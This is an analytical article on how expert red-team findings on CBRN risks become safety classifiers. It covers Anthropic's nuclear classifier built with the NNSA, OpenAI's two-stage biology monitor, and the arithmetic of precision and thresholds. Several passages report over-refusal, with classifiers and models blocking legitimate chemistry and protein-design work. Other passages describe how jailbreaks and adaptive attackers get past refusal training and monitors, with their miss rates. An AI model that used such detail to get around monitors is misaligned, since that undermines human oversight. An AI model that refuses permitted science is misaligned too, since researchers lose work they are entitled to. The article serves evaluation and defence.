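# Turning expert red-team findings into classifiers for hazardous conversations

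## From an expert's finding to an automatic flag

In expert red teaming, subject specialists try to get dangerous help from an AI model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Developers commission these tests especially for CBRN risks, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the knowledge behind them. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, also used specialists' knowledge to build classifiers, which automatically label all or part of a conversation as concerning or benign. Many of these classifiers run during the conversation, and a concerning label can stop a reply partway through.

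Weapons scientists don't monitor the traffic themselves, so their knowledge has to become written rules, then examples, then a score with a cut-off. Some of it can be lost at every step.

### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to answer anyway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing an early classifier system, reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers added refused over 95%. The 14% shows that refusal training gave little protection against deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show how the model treated plainly worded requests, because all the prompts were jailbreaks, many of them among the most effective then known.

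*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, reports an attempt at more training of the same kind. Models were trained further on attacks that had succeeded, but what they learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. The company can also change a separate classifier without changing the main model, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such an adjustment often takes one to ten days. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors whose flags block a reply and trigger an automated review, with human review when needed.

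### Why the companies need outsiders

Much of the important information about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency's staff wrote risk indicators (features that separate a concerning conversation from a legitimate one) in a form that Anthropic could legally read.

According to OpenAI, most expert red teamers know too little about biological risk to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have no practice at breaking models. The company engages both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon also works with specialised third parties on CBRN testing, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

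Expert red-teaming has its own limits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares it with automated tests, which are repeatable but poor at imitating long conversations, and with human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The results of both expert red-teaming and uplift trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get.

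The hardest part is that much of the dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science and is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a case in which a biology classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. Grant applications are routine in science, but this one was for gain-of-function research on a virus with no licensed treatment. Deciding whether a flag like that is correct requires someone who knows the field.

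### The chain

Specialists first question a model and note which answers would bring someone closer to a weapon. Their notes become the basis for a written description of what is concerning. This may be a list of risk indicators, a taxonomy (a graded list of content categories that the company blocks or allows) or a constitution, which for a classifier means written rules used to generate its training data. The description must also cover harmless uses. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names three classes: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and an intermediate class of uses that could be permissible but bear on the threats the company worries about.

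The next step is to gather labelled examples. Many are synthetic prompts, which a model or a staff member writes in place of messages from real users. The company then makes the classifier, which is commonly another language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. A prompted classifier is a general model that receives the rules as instructions, while a fine-tuned classifier is a model trained further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes more preparation, but the specialised model can cost much less to run.

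The classifier typically produces a score, and the company picks a threshold above which it flags a conversation. The company decides separately how to respond to a flag. It can block the reply, add instructions that steer the model towards a safer one, or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Repeated flags can lead to a warning or a closed account.

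Then the testing starts again. When Anthropic revised the biology classifier for its model Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it went through nearly the whole sequence in several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research content.

### Three things an expert's finding can be for

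When a company says a classifier was "built with experts", the experts may have helped write the rules, supplied training data (the examples from which the classifier learns), or supplied test data (the examples used to measure how well it learned). They may have done only one of these.

In the nuclear case, the government specialists supplied the indicators, which served as rules, and example prompts for testing. Anthropic used these prompts to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and had the agency confirm that the scores matched the labels. OpenAI describes a similar split for biology, in which biosecurity experts shape its policies and people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology help create and validate the evaluation data.

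Expert knowledge often reaches the training data indirectly. In Sharma and colleagues' method, a helpful-only model (one trained to answer without refusing) writes the questions and answers based on the rules. Expert knowledge can reach the data more directly when a red teamer finds a working attack, because Anthropic can then have a language model generate many variations of it and train a classifier to block them.

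A classifier tested on examples much like its training data will look better than it is, so Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the training examples. A subtler problem arises when the same experts supply both the rules and the test. High agreement then shows that the classifier follows the experts' description, but not that the description is complete, because a danger that nobody wrote down will be missing from the test as well.

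### Counting the errors

A false positive is a benign conversation that the classifier flags. A false negative is a concerning one that it lets through. Four rates build on these:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of truly concerning conversations that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly concerning.
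- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The first is a fraction of all benign conversations, the second a fraction of all flags, and the two can be wildly different. The link between them is a short piece of probability. A randomly chosen conversation is both concerning and flagged with probability recall × base rate. It is benign and flagged with probability false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first quantity as a share of the two together:

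precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical example, a service handles one million conversations, of which ten are concerning. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine or ten of the concerning conversations, along with 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Precision is therefore 9.5 / 1,009.5, a little under 1%, so roughly 99 in every 100 flags are false alarms.

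The classifier in this example is sound, but concerning conversations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the rest produces far more false alerts than real ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, uses the standard name for overlooking this, the base-rate fallacy. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of AI agents that go beyond their instructions, and its best one had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the test set, 8.1% of cases were bad, so the formula gives a precision of about 60%. If the same detector ran on the invented traffic above, with ten bad cases in a million, only about one alert in 5,900 would be real.

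*Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which studies the detection of hidden intentions in language models, calls high precision "an artefact of high prevalence" and finds that it collapses at a base rate of 5%. Weapons questions are much rarer than that. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as "rare but high-stakes" but gives no figure.

The harm from a precision of 1% depends on what a flag triggers. If it only blocks a reply, it wrongly interrupts one benign conversation in a thousand, which a company might well accept. If it closed accounts automatically, nearly everyone who lost an account would be innocent. A second check can raise precision considerably because concerning conversations are much more common among flagged conversations than in the original traffic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second classifier keeps 90% of the concerning conversations flagged by the first and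 2% of the benign ones. About 9 concerning and 20 benign conversations remain, so precision rises to about 30%. Real second checks probably do worse than this, since the benign conversations that reach them are the ones the first classifier already got wrong.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more concerning conversations but also flags more benign ones. The table extends the invented example of one million conversations to three thresholds.

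| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Concerning conversations missed, of 10 | Benign conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 3 | about 100 | 6.5% |

The high threshold has the best precision but also misses the most. The right row depends on how much worse it is to miss a weapons conversation than to block a homework question, which no formula can determine.

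Developers tend to decide first how many false positives they will accept, then maximize recall within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit was that false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They could let a lightweight first classifier flag far more than that, because its flags went to a second classifier instead of directly causing refusals.

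An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness held up well against attackers but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic later acknowledged that its production classifiers might be less robust than a public challenge had implied, because they were smaller models and aimed for fewer false positives than the version outsiders had attacked. A robustness figure applies to one classifier at one threshold and may not hold for the product.

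A company can also block requests that it considers very likely benign but too close to hazardous content to risk allowing. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. Narrowing the margin reduces false positives, but without a better classifier it also increases misses. Retraining can reduce both errors at once by producing a classifier that separates hazardous conversations from harmless ones more accurately.

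A red-team result is therefore nearly worthless on its own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-driven genetic design, notes that a screen that refuses everything never fails a red-team test. The paper also tested its screen on 605 genes with no recorded hazard, and the screen wrongly flagged 6.8% of them. That figure depends on which genes were counted as benign, because the test left out genes that could defensibly be flagged.

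### Whose conversations count as traffic

The false-positive figures that companies publish often cover all their traffic. When concerning conversations are very rare, the share of traffic flagged nearly equals the false-positive rate. That makes it a fair measure of the nuisance to an average user, but a poor guide to how often biologists or chemists are wrongly flagged.

A refusal rate measured across all traffic can hide how often a classifier blocks specialists, because they account for so few of the conversations. Suppose one conversation in a thousand comes from a working chemist (an invented share) and the classifier blocks all of them. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic, which is very good for the general public. With the invented share, that rate would also be compatible with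 blocking half the chemists' conversations. Setting the threshold on general chat has the same weakness, because specialists' conversations barely affect the total that the developer is trying to keep down.

The chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues blocked a much larger share of some test sets than of others. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. On 1,000 chemistry-related chats from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.5% for the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% for the chemistry part of GPQA, which consists of graduate-level problems. GPQA questions are deliberately difficult and don't represent a chemist's usual work, so the true rate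 for professionals could be well below 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at equal robustness, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that the small ones did not understand the chemistry well enough.

Precision also depends on the population a classifier is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. Three of them flagged "hard negatives", harmless cases chosen to resemble attacks, more often than ordinary harmless cases. The paper concludes that a precision figure means little unless evaluators state which harmless cases they used. For a biology classifier, a virologist's routine conversations are hard negatives.

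Direct evidence on specialists' requests is more recent. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that kept the task constant and changed only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a pathogen of intermediate concern, or one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse than the others, and 99.8% of their refusals fell under a single safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusals came from a layer somewhere in the access path rather than from the model weighing each case. That seems plausible, though a model that habitually gives stock refusals could produce the same pattern.

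A model's refusal rate was also a poor guide to its judgement. Weidener and colleagues scored each model with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, or here, roughly how much more often a model refused the riskier prompts than the benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at picking out the dual-use prompts.

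## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

In the nuclear case, the specialists worked for the US government, and much of what they knew was classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. Its staff began red-teaming Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the agency and the department's national laboratories.

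### A year of testing in secret

Axios made the tests public in November 2024 in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The specialists started with Claude 3 Sonnet and could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot programme running to February 2025. Anthropic believed that nobody had run a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top-secret environment before. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for government use.

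The secure setting presumably let the specialists draw on classified knowledge when they wrote questions and judged answers. On an ordinary connection, a well-informed question could itself have revealed classified information. The tests also fit a memorandum President Biden had issued a month before the Axios story, which called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test the safety of AI in classified settings.

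Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it would share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but its public account of the classifier, nine months later, also omits the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude gave the specialists anything dangerous, came close to doing so, or lacked the knowledge to be useful.

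### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After about a year of testing, Anthropic and the agency moved from measuring the risk to building a defence. According to Anthropic, the agency drew on its red teaming to compile a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned it into a classifier that can label conversations in real time. They have not said whether this was a general model given the indicators as instructions or a model trained specially for the job.

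The partners next had to test the classifier, which required conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it couldn't give the agency their real conversations with Claude. The agency, in turn, couldn't tell a private company everything it knew about weapons. Anthropic calls this information gap between the two organisations the most challenging part of the project, harder than the technical work.

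Anthropic got around both restrictions by generating hundreds of synthetic prompts from the agency's examples. Each prompt had an expected label, and the agency confirmed that the classifier's scores agreed with those labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the process.

According to this account, the agency gave Anthropic a list, some examples and its comments, and Anthropic gave the agency invented conversations with scores attached. Anthropic shared no user chats outside the company and received no classified documents.

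The arrangement had drawbacks. The government's specialists judged only invented conversations, so Anthropic's staff had to decide how to classify ambiguous real ones. The list could also include only what the agency was free to release. If some of the signs a weapons scientist would look for are secret, the classifier cannot use them, and nobody outside the agency can estimate how much that matters.

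### Test material or training material?

Accounts differ on whether the synthetic prompts were used to train the classifier or only to validate it. Anthropic describes them only as a way to validate it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, published on the day of the announcement, says the company used them "to train and test" the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, like Anthropic, says the prompts were developed for validation.

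Anthropic probably didn't train the classifier on the same prompts it later used to score it, which would have made the results close to worthless. Axios refers to "that list of synthetic prompts" straight after describing a list of indicators, so it may well have confused the prompts with the indicators.

Anthropic's version leaves a milder form of the same problem. Each time a developer adjusts a classifier and retests it on the same prompts, the adjustments fit those prompts a little better than they fit real conversations. New prompts for every round would avoid this. Anthropic doesn't say whether it wrote any, or which round its published figures come from.

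### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reports that, in preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The announcement and the press coverage led with the accuracy figure, rounded to 96%. It is the least useful of the three because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test. Weapons conversations are very rare in real traffic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate there.

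The mix in this test can be worked out from the published percentages. There were no false positives, so every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. Those misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, which gives:

share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

A classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored about 73% for accuracy on this test, or anywhere from about 71% to 75% given the rounding in the published figures. This makes the 96% accuracy less impressive than it looks on its own.

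Anthropic says only that there were hundreds of prompts, while FedScoop reports more than 300. If the percentages come from a set of roughly 300, about 220 of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were benign. The smallest set above 300 that reproduces both percentages has between 312 and 319 prompts, with 12 misses and 79 to 90 benign prompts. These counts, and everything that follows from them here, are inferences from published figures, because neither Anthropic nor the agency has released a breakdown.

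Zero errors in 80 attempts sounds like perfection, but it is weak evidence for a very low error rate. Suppose that the classifier's true false-positive rate on such prompts is f. If the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all 80 without a false flag is (1 − f)^80. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

If the true false-positive rate were higher than 3.7%, the test would produce no false positives less than 5% of the time. Lower rates are hard to rule out, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign nuclear conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none in the test. To show with the same confidence that the rate is under 0.1%, the partners would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives.

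The real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula's 3.7% suggests, because Anthropic generated its test cases from the agency's examples. Prompts generated from the same example tend to resemble each other, and eighty similar prompts carry less information than eighty unrelated ones.

The exact false-positive rate matters because so few nuclear conversations are concerning. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 benign nuclear conversations and ten concerning ones, a rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms alongside nine or ten correct flags. A rate of 3.7% would produce 370 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of all flags would be correct. The published test found no false positives, which is compatible with both rates. Anthropic took this result as a sign that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but 80 prompts are too few to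 support that conclusion.

The detection rate is better supported, because most of the prompts were concerning. With about 220 concerning prompts, the range of statistical uncertainty is roughly 91% to 97%. That range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that real weapons-seekers write differently from the test prompts, which Anthropic says were clear examples.

The two kinds of error are easy to mix up. Axios first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, then corrected the story. In the invented batch above, the mistaken reading would mean 520 false alarms, while the correct one means that the classifier misses, on average, about one concerning conversation in every two batches.

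### On real conversations

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic. It called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards. Semafor reported that the classifier could "block" concerning conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example. Neither detail matches Anthropic's description, in which the classifier monitors conversations and nuclear energy is a benign topic.

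The classifier soon produced false positives with real users, which it had not done in the synthetic test. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons back in the news, and when people asked Claude about them, the classifier flagged some conversations that were unrelated to misuse. The makers of a synthetic test can hardly anticipate this kind of error, because it depends on what the public is talking about at the time. For the same reason, the classifier's false-positive rate changes with the news.

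Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A conversation about a country's nuclear weapons can look suspicious on its own, but it is much easier to recognise as a discussion of the news when reviewed alongside other flagged conversations about the same events. Anthropic reports that this added context allowed the summarization step to correctly identify these exchanges as harmless.

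The second step works well with monitoring, where a flag can wait for review. It would help much less if every flag immediately cut off a reply, because people asking about the news would lose their answers before anyone looked at the wider pattern. It also can't catch hazardous conversations that the classifier misses, because it only covers flagged ones.

The evidence that the classifier catches real attempts is thinner. Anthropic gives one example, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude in the usual way and didn't know the classifier was live. That strengthens the evidence, because they couldn't have shaped their prompts to suit or defeat the classifier. But the prompts were meant to look concerning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether the classifier missed any. It describes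 no case in which the classifier caught an actual user seeking help with a weapon.

That may simply mean that such users are extremely rare, but it leaves the detection rate on real traffic unknown. Estimating it would require searching the conversations that the classifier did not flag, and with so few concerning ones to find, the search would have to be enormous. Anthropic says the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic but gives no number.

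### How thorough was the probing?

The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf has raised a more basic objection. If the model's training data contained no secret nuclear material, testing it can't show that the specialists' probing was thorough, because the model couldn't output those secrets however good or bad the questions were.

How much this hurts the classifier depends on where the indicators came from. Anthropic says the red teaming informed them, so anything the red teaming missed could also be missing from the list. But the agency's specialists already knew about nuclear weapons and could probably have written much of the list without testing Claude, in which case a weak test would do it limited harm. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth because neither the findings nor the indicators are public.

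Anthropic's published case for the project is mostly about future models. Anthropic argues that as models become more capable, developers need to keep watching whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On that view, it makes sense to build the monitor before a model knows enough to be dangerous. The classifier also labels what people are trying to do, and an attempt to get help with a weapon is worth noticing even when the model can't help. This is a reasonable argument for having a nuclear classifier, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf's point about whether this one rests on a thorough search.

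The agency's check of the labels doesn't show whether the list of indicators has gaps either. The agency supplied both the indicators and the examples the test was based on, so the test probably misses whatever the list misses.

### Sharing it with other developers

In its announcement, Anthropic called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for any AI developer and promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

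The software may well be easy to copy, but the indicators and the specialists who check the labels are harder to obtain, and both come from the NNSA. The announcement describes other developers building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so the blueprint works only for companies that the agency is willing and able to help.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) came out of workshops the Forum held during 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. At the outset, experts warned that progress on nuclear risks is difficult without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. To avoid this difficulty, the Forum set aside weapons development and studied the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. Its experts worried most about the theft of weapons-usable material and the sabotage of a nuclear site.

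A classifier built to recognise talk of weapons development is poorly suited to those dangers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many risks to nuclear sites resemble the risks to other critical infrastructure, and that harmful nuclear knowledge is hard to separate from these broader risks, unlike harmful knowledge in biology and chemistry. It also argues that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, not learning hazardous facts. If that is right, protecting the material may do more good than even a perfect nuclear classifier. The argument is weaker for a government that already has the material but lacks expertise, a case the workshops did not set out to examine.

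The Frontier Model Forum's update mentions classifiers only briefly, as one of several possible safeguards. It links to Anthropic's account but describes classifiers that "flag keywords", which would be a much cruder tool than the one Anthropic describes. Reactor engineers, cancer doctors and weapons designers use many of the same words, and the agency's indicators were meant to tell their conversations apart. The update also leaves open what further safeguards are needed and which industry should provide them.

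It does not report that any other company has adopted the classifier. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers could be sharing the method without making it public. Frontier Model Forum's page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can themselves spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and says that material will be published only after experts have reviewed it.

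### The partnership in 2026

When the tests first became public in 2024, Axios asked whether such partnerships would outlast the change of president. Seven months into Donald Trump's second term, Anthropic announced the classifier and said that its work with the agency was continuing.

The trouble came from a dispute unrelated to the classifier. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that could keep military contractors from working with it.

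The order also applied to the nuclear agency. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had six months, until the end of August, to phase the technology out. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. The Pentagon doesn't run the NNSA, however, and no outcome of the Energy Department's review seems to have become public.

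Anthropic can keep running the classifier whatever the review decides, because it already has the indicators. Updating it would be harder. To red team new versions of Claude, the agency would have to use the technology that the order told it to give up. It might be able to check the labels on new synthetic prompts without using that technology, but it would still have to be willing to work with Anthropic. Without either kind of help, Anthropic would be relying on a list that the specialists drew up after testing Claude models from 2024, and its own staff would have to decide how the list applies to newer models.

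In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting more analysts to keep its models from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. These analysts can review flags and rewrite rules, but hiring them doesn't give the company access to classified information.

Anthropic also publishes less about nuclear weapons than about biological and chemical ones when it reports on its newest models. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, includes a full set of chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section. The card's two capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction are also chemical and biological. Anthropic names real-time classifiers among its main protections in those fields, and it has published far more about how they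 work than about how the nuclear classifier works.

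## OpenAI's two-stage monitor for biology

Much less of biology is classified than of nuclear weapons design, so OpenAI could write a taxonomy directly with outside scientists and ask biologists to label test conversations. It didn't need a government agency to turn secrets into an unclassified list. OpenAI keeps its detailed policy private but has published the taxonomy's outline and test figures for several versions of its monitor.

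### A trial run on o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. The company judged that neither had reached its "High" capability level for biology, at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. But it thought its models were close, and before the release it added a monitor that reasons about whether a conversation is safe and can block the reply. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety document released with them, describes one test of the monitor.

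Red teamers spent about 1,000 hours looking for biological risks and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated what the monitor would have done with those conversations. It missed four:

recall = 305 / 309 ≈ 98.7%

Allowing for chance, the true recall on conversations like these is probably between about 97% and 99.6%. The range would be somewhat wider if many of the conversations were similar.

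The bigger limitation is that this was a simulation using recorded conversations, which don't change when the monitor blocks a reply. A real attacker would notice the missing reply and could try a different approach. OpenAI acknowledges that the test does not cover attackers who adapt, and says it relies on additional human monitoring for them. The 98.7% is therefore closer to the share of first attempts the monitor would stop than to the share of determined attackers it would defeat.

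OpenAI also gave no false-positive figure. The test couldn't have produced one, because red teamers had marked all 309 conversations as unsafe.

According to the system card, OpenAI used the conversations from those 1,000 hours to test the monitor. OpenAI does not say that it also trained the monitor on them.

### From a threat model to a taxonomy

Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. It was the first release the company treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and described this classification as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a much fuller account of how expert knowledge shaped the safeguards.

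OpenAI began with a threat model describing who might use its model to cause biological harm, how they might do it and where AI would help them. It developed the threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including some from SecureBio. They mapped the stages of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus, and outside experts checked the map.

OpenAI then looked for the critical steps. A step was critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, if several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and if AI could play a central part in completing it. The company could then concentrate its defences on those steps. On this view, dull troubleshooting advice matters more than an alarming-sounding fact if only the advice removes a real obstacle.

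OpenAI's formal definition of High capability concerns novices, but during the threat modelling the specialists also identified a danger that a model might help people with existing expertise create or modify known threats. OpenAI therefore decided to guard against both risks before the launch.

The threat model also suggested that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. If that is right, one leaked answer is unlikely to be enough, and OpenAI has time to notice and close a suspicious account. Much of OpenAI's argument for its safeguards depends on this assumption. The company says it will revisit its assumptions as models, laboratory services and world politics change.

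OpenAI derived a taxonomy from the threat model. The table lists its three most important levels and how the system was meant to treat each.

| Level | What it covers | Ordinary users | Users with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons processes and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine or a therapy | No detailed, practical help | Detailed help allowed |
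| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory or computational work | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI used the same taxonomy in three parts of the system. It trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The monitor sorted replies into the taxonomy's categories and blocked the unsafe ones. The company also used the taxonomy to select accounts for human review. Specialists in biological threats took part in these reviews, which could lead to a ban or, in extreme cases, a report to the police.

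Using the same taxonomy for the model, the monitor and account review keeps them consistent, but it also means that a mistake in the taxonomy affects all three. If the experts put a dangerous kind of help on the wrong level, the model will give it, the monitor will let it through and the account reviewers will have no reason to look at the account.

OpenAI's middle level depends on what an answer would enable, whatever the person wants it for, whereas the nuclear agency's indicators were meant to identify people developing weapons. A vaccine researcher's request for detailed help with growing a virus falls into this level, and blocking the answer is correct under the policy. OpenAI therefore doesn't count the block as a false positive, although the researcher would surely consider it a mistake.

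### How the two stages work

A fast topic classifier first checks whether each piece of text in ChatGPT agent's traffic is about biology. Only text about biology goes on to a slower reasoning monitor, a language model that determines which category of the taxonomy a reply falls into, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it.

This is a cascade, in which a cheap first check passes only some conversations to a more expensive second one. OpenAI uses this design because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about biology, and running a reasoning model over all their conversations would be slow and expensive. Anthropic later adopted a cascade too.

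In each turn of a conversation, the system scans the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final output. The tool calls matter because an agent can collect material from many websites before it replies to the user, and a harmless-looking request can lead to a hazardous search.

OpenAI built the monitor as a backstop for the model's own training, so it also measured how often the model answered safely without the monitor. The model did so on 87.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs and on 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. That left about 12% of the first set and 3% of the second for the monitor to catch, and these are presumably the hardest cases, since the model had already failed on them.

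### Reading the four figures

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on different material.

| Stage | Task | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from everything else | Sample representing real traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

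OpenAI chose a threshold for the topic classifier that gave a recall of at least 0.95 and a precision of 0.737. For every 100 pieces of biology text in the traffic, the classifier passed on about 130 pieces to the reasoning monitor, of which 96 were about biology and 34 were not. Those 34 take some computing time, but a user loses an answer because of them only if the reasoning monitor also gets them wrong.

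The reasoning monitor's test set was much harder. Some examples were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled each example by hand and calibrated their labels against one another.

Retesting a monitor on its predecessor's mistakes is bound to give a lower score than testing it on everything a red-teaming campaign turned up, so a recall of 83.8% on such a set doesn't mean that the monitor had deteriorated since April, when the figure was 98.7%. For the same reason, the 16% that it missed is probably a poor estimate of what it would miss among plainly worded requests. It is a better measure of how the monitor handles skilled attackers and ambiguous science, where a safeguard of this kind is most useful.

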